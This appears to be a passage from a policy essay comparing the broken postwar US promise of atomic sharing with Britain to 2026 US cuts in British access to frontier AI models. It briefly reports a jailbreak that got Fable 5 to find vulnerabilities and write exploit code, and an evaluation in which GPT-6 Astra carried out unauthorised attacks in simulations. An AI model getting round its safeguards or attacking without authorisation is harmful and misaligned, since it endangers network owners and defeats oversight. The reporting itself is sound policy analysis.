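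In return, Britain got exchanges in nine technical areas, including health and safety, extraction chemistry and the detection of distant nuclear explosions, but only "insofar as this is permitted by the laws of the respective countries". When David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, spoke about them publicly that August, officials told the Associated Press that the exchanges did not cover weapons (*Britain, Canada, U.S. Share Atomic Secrets*).

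The two sides described the bargain differently. Lord Inverchapel, the British ambassador, welcomed "a new and hopeful chapter" and expected the partnership to grow rapidly. Two weeks later Lovett assured Congress that the exchange of information was "heavily loaded in our favor" and that "we stand to learn more than we give". Lovett was closer to the truth, as Arneson conceded in 1953 that the United States had been more restrictive than the British wanted, which he blamed on the Act.

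### Was the promise broken?

The strongest evidence that the United States broke the agreement is the clause on how the collaboration could end. Roosevelt had agreed that it would continue until both governments chose to end it. The Americans ended most of it without Britain's consent, first by administrative decision in 1945 and then by law in 1946. An American record from 1947 refers to the "nonconformance" of the United States with an agreement on exchanging information, which had "irked the British", but State Department files do not make clear which agreement the writer meant.

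The end of the war is a good defence of the American position against a claim based on the Quebec Agreement, but a weak one against a promise made expressly for the postwar period. The fear of spies is a stronger defence, but Roosevelt and Churchill had not made their promise conditional on security, and the Americans could have asked Britain to tighten its precautions before they stopped sharing.

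The aide-mémoire's legal weakness is a better defence, but it shows only that Britain could not enforce the promise. Truman could still have told Congress about it and asked for an exemption, but he did neither.

"Full collaboration" was vague enough to give American officials some room to withhold designs for plutonium plants, but it is much harder to read the phrase as permitting a general halt to sharing.

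Britain agreed to cancel the aide-mémoire in 1948. In the first paragraph of the modus vivendi, the three governments declared all their atomic agreements "null and of no effect", except for a memorandum on patents, the uranium trust, some letters about Brazil and the public declaration of 15 November 1945. The exceptions include a document dated 19 September 1944, the day of the aide-mémoire, but it is an amendment to the patent memorandum. The aide-mémoire is not on the list, and the State Department editors name it among the wartime agreements that the Americans wanted to end. The modus vivendi also cancelled the memorandum on "full and effective cooperation" and Britain's right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb.

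The January 1948 agreement ended the promise by joint consent, as the aide-mémoire required, but it came 17 months after the McMahon Act. By then Britain was giving up rights it had been unable to use. "Broken promise" is therefore a fair description of American conduct between the end of the war and that agreement, if it means a political promise and not a legal obligation.

### Britain's bomb and the return of sharing

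Attlee and a small group of ministers decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb. The McMahon Act was one reason, but the programme was already under way, since the government had announced its plutonium reactors months before the Act passed. In early 1946 the British had asked the Americans to make weapons available or supply the data needed to produce them, at least until UN control worked, but they got neither. Britain tested its first bomb off the coast of Western Australia on 3 October 1952.

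The Americans had tried to repair the relationship before then. The State Department's *A Program for Tripartite Negotiations* (1949) proposed new talks with Britain and Canada, partly because the uranium arrangements were about to expire. This time officials would consult congressional leaders at the start and get the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's approval before reaching a final agreement.

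The talks collapsed soon after Klaus Fuchs, by then a senior scientist in the British programme, confessed to spying in January 1950. His case helps to explain why the 1946 ban lasted so long, but not why it was passed, because nobody in Congress knew about him then. Britain was embarrassed again in 1951, when the British diplomat Donald Maclean fled to Moscow. Maclean had been a Soviet agent throughout his time as a secretary of the Combined Policy Committee, and he had sat on the small group that drafted the modus vivendi.

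Congress loosened the law in stages. In 1954 it allowed allies to receive some information about the use and effects of nuclear weapons, but not about how to make them. It went further in 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik in October 1957 and Britain had tested its own hydrogen bombs. Congress now permitted the exchange of weapon design information with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Only Britain, which had built its bomb without American help, met this condition.

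The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. It covers the exchange of classified information about nuclear weapons. A 1959 amendment added transfers of nuclear material and weapon components. Unlike the aide-mémoire, the agreement is a published treaty that went before Congress. The governments used to have to renew the provisions on transfers, usually every ten years, but an amendment that took effect in November 2024 removed the expiry date. Either government can still end the agreement by giving notice.

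## What does the episode show about secrecy and promises between allies over advanced AI?

Writers on AI governance have used the early atomic years mostly to argue about secrecy and agreements between rivals. They have paid less attention to the promise to Britain, but it became more relevant in 2026, when the US government twice interrupted British access to frontier models, the most capable AI models of the time.

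### How writers on AI use the history

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that they disagree about secrecy. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, argue that secrecy can badly damage deliberation inside governments and the trust that cooperation needs. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2022 that secrets leak, citing the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project. According to Hatz, Ord uses this point to argue against leaving AI safety work until powerful AI is nearly ready. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, Ord expects that the main ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety research.

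The atomic case supports only part of Ord's argument. Despite Fuchs's spying, the American monopoly lasted four years, because the Soviet Union also needed uranium and large plants. Four years would be a long time for AI safety research. But a thief who copied a finished AI model would need much less industry to use it, so a leak could reduce the leader's advantage more today.

The promise to Britain is better evidence for Zaidi and Dafoe's argument. Stalin had spies inside the project, while Bush and Congress did not know about the promise, which needed their support.

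Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes a more hopeful lesson from the alliance. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will take charge of building AGI, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He suggests that a group of democracies could join the effort under something like the Quebec Agreement. Britain would contribute the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip supply chain. He likes the agreement because the partners pooled resources and needed each other's consent to use the weapon, and he thinks a similar arrangement would provide useful checks on superintelligence.

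Aschenbrenner does not discuss what happened to the agreement after the war. The consent rule he admires alarmed the senators who learned of it in 1947, and Britain soon gave it up. He says in a footnote that Congress should not be kept as ignorant as it was of the Manhattan Project, which is sensible but hard to reconcile with his use of a secret pact as the model.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is less optimistic about allies. In it, a fictional American company has agreed to share its models before deployment with the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models. The company counts a model as deployed only when it is released to outside customers, so the British government knows nothing about the powerful models the company uses internally. In 1946, American officials read the promise of "full and effective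 cooperation" almost as narrowly.

None of these writers gives much attention to the promise to Britain. Aschenbrenner cites the Quebec Agreement but not the aide-mémoire or the McMahon Act. Hatz's discussion of the early atomic years mentions Bohr's appeals to the two leaders but not the aide-mémoire or the Act. Ord's argument, as Hatz reports it, depends on the wider history of Soviet spying. Zaidi and Dafoe list Bohr's proposal first among seven plans for international control, and their nine general lessons are about such agreements, not about whether allies keep their word.

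### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Both were versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer networks. The order also applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

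Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on which sensitive technologies may pass to foreigners. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), American officials were already nervous because Anthropic itself had warned that Mythos could find flaws hackers might use against critical networks. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, mentions reports that the White House feared China would get access.

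These were serious reasons. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If officials believed the safeguards had failed, they had grounds to act before they knew the extent of the failure.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak revealed nothing special. In its tests, several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government's treatment of its main competitor is hard to reconcile with a general alarm about cyber capabilities. During the ban, OpenAI released an updated cybersecurity model that scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing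 known vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. OpenAI also expanded its partnerships in Canada, France, Germany, Japan and other allied countries. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) found no explanation for the difference. A few days later, OpenAI restricted its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to approved customers at the administration's request.

The British government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to restore British access. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* that a source close to President Trump had told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of this. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) described growing fears in Britain of an American "kill switch". The refusal was especially awkward because AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

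The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the US government earlier access to important new models, computing power for official testers' research and staff to work with those testers. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 was at first available again only to American organisations the government had approved.

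The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* quotes a minister from the United Arab Emirates who wanted trusted partners to help design the controls "rather than having something that gets imposed". Trump's explanation was that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe was losing its way as a place for business. This argument concerns economic advantage and doesn't show that British users were a security risk.

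### AISI's access to new models

Unlike ordinary customers, AISI needs new models before their release, early enough for the company to fix what the testers find. It could reportedly still test Mythos 5 while the model was limited to selected American organisations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first offering it to Britain's AISI, although comparable American organisations had access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times for the story. Anthropic gave no public explanation. British officials feared a wider turn to protectionism among American companies, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported worries that only Washington would review frontier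 models. But according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), the Cabinet Office said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them, Politico reported on 24 September. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all of which the companies had launched on 22 September. The request was for a delay rather than a permanent ban, but if the delay lasted past a model's launch, AISI could not test that model before release.

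The administration withdrew the request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), again relaying The Telegraph, reported on 12 October that American developers could once more give AISI early access without offending the administration. The report did not mention Mythos 5.1. In mid-November, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) pointed out that AISI still had no legal power to make companies share their models and could no longer take privileged access for granted.

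Britain had no agreement to invoke in any of these disputes. The closest was the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum that the two governments signed in September 2025 during Trump's state visit. It covered AI, quantum computing and civil nuclear power, and encouraged AISI to work with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But it was not legally binding and did not promise Britain access to any model. American officials reportedly suspended it that December because they were unhappy with Britain's position in separate trade talks.

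### The two cases compared

| | 1944–46 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What was promised | "Full collaboration" after the war, until both sides agreed to end it | No known promise of access |
| Who was bound | Roosevelt, politically; Congress had approved nothing | Nobody; companies share by choice |
| Who knew | A few leaders and officials | The public knew of the June order the same day and read of the September request in the press |
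| What Britain could withhold | Uranium and scientists | Mainly the work of its testers |
| How long the cut lasted | Until 1958 for weapon design, with limited exchanges from 1948 | 18 days for the June order; 17 days for the September request |

As the first row of the table shows, Britain could complain in 2026 that it had been treated badly, but not that the Americans had broken a promise. A promise might not have helped much anyway. If Anthropic had signed a contract with the British government, the export order would still have overridden it, much as the McMahon Act overrode the aide-mémoire.

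Ignorance also explains less of the American decision in 2026 than it did in 1946. The White House knew exactly what Britain wanted in June 2026, and refused. This time the American policy was unclear, because the June letter did not explain the danger and outsiders could not tell which models the administration would restrict next.

The biggest change is in bargaining power. In 1948 British negotiators had uranium to trade, whereas today they would have to rely on AISI's work. Evaluators in the United States use AISI's best-known tool, Inspect, a framework for running tests on AI models, but it is open-source, so Britain cannot threaten to withdraw it. The institute's skilled staff are a stronger bargaining asset. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, judged that AISI had more capacity overall than CAISI. On 28 September, while the White House request was in force, AISI published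 an evaluation showing that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations. American companies and officials would lose something if that work stopped, though probably less than they would have lost without uranium in 1948.

Other allies have industrial leverage but do not seem to have used it. In late June, the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, while Washington was still restricting their access to models.

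The cuts of 2026 were very short by comparison, but that is only partly reassuring. Because Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign, the June order shut out Americans too, which gave Washington a strong reason to settle quickly. If AI companies build reliable nationality checks, the government could exclude allies without inconveniencing Americans and would be under less pressure to relent. The gradual return of Mythos 5, with approved American organisations first, suggests how that might work.

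There are other reasons for caution about the comparison. Governments owned the bomb project, while private companies own the leading AI models and can refuse to share them for their own reasons, as Anthropic may have done with Mythos 5.1. Britain had helped develop the bomb and wanted the knowledge to build its own. In 2026 it was asking to use and test finished products, which was a smaller request, and it had a weaker claim to them. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that the early atomic period is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome.

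A country that loses access to the best AI also has alternatives that Attlee lacked. It can turn to another American company or to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are Chinese and only some months behind the frontier. Britain needed more than five years from its decision to build a bomb to its first test. But for AISI, open-weight models are no substitute, because its staff cannot learn whether a new American model is safe by studying a different one.

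### What would make a promise last

The 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement has lasted much longer than the aide-mémoire, probably in part because Congress changed the law before the two governments signed the agreement. Congress could take a similar approach to AI by writing an exemption for approved allied testers into export law, or at least by requiring the government to give notice and reasons before it cuts them off. Anthropic has also called for government decisions about AI releases to follow a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would restrain arbitrary orders, but it would not by itself give Britain any rights.

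Britain could also legislate. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Parliament could require tests for any model sold in Britain, but it could not free an American company from an American export order. A company that could not obey both might stop selling its newest models in Britain.

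If a promise were public, Congress would know of it before changing the law, and breaking the promise would be more embarrassing. But publicity alone may achieve little, since the United States suspended the Technology Prosperity Deal, a published agreement, over a trade dispute.

Mutual dependence probably works better than a promise. Britain's uranium and its own bombs did more to restore atomic sharing than the aide-mémoire did. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to develop specialities beyond testing models before release, such as methods for verifying AI agreements and tracing what AI agents do. If American companies and agencies came to rely on this work, they would have a reason to keep sharing. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute doubts that the present arrangement can last, and has called any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious". He argues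 that Washington sees its AI lead as a security asset and may regard foreign safety institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

McBride's argument also suggests why Britain might not get a formal commitment. An American government that values its freedom to restrict AI has little reason to sign that freedom away, and asking it to could replace a useful vagueness with a clear refusal. Attlee got such a refusal when he pressed Truman to define "full and effective cooperation". Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, fairly calls AISI's access a system of patronage, but that system gave the institute early access to a series of frontier models, and its testers found dozens of vulnerabilities before release. Informal access is worth having while it lasts, as long as Britain does not plan as though it were a right.
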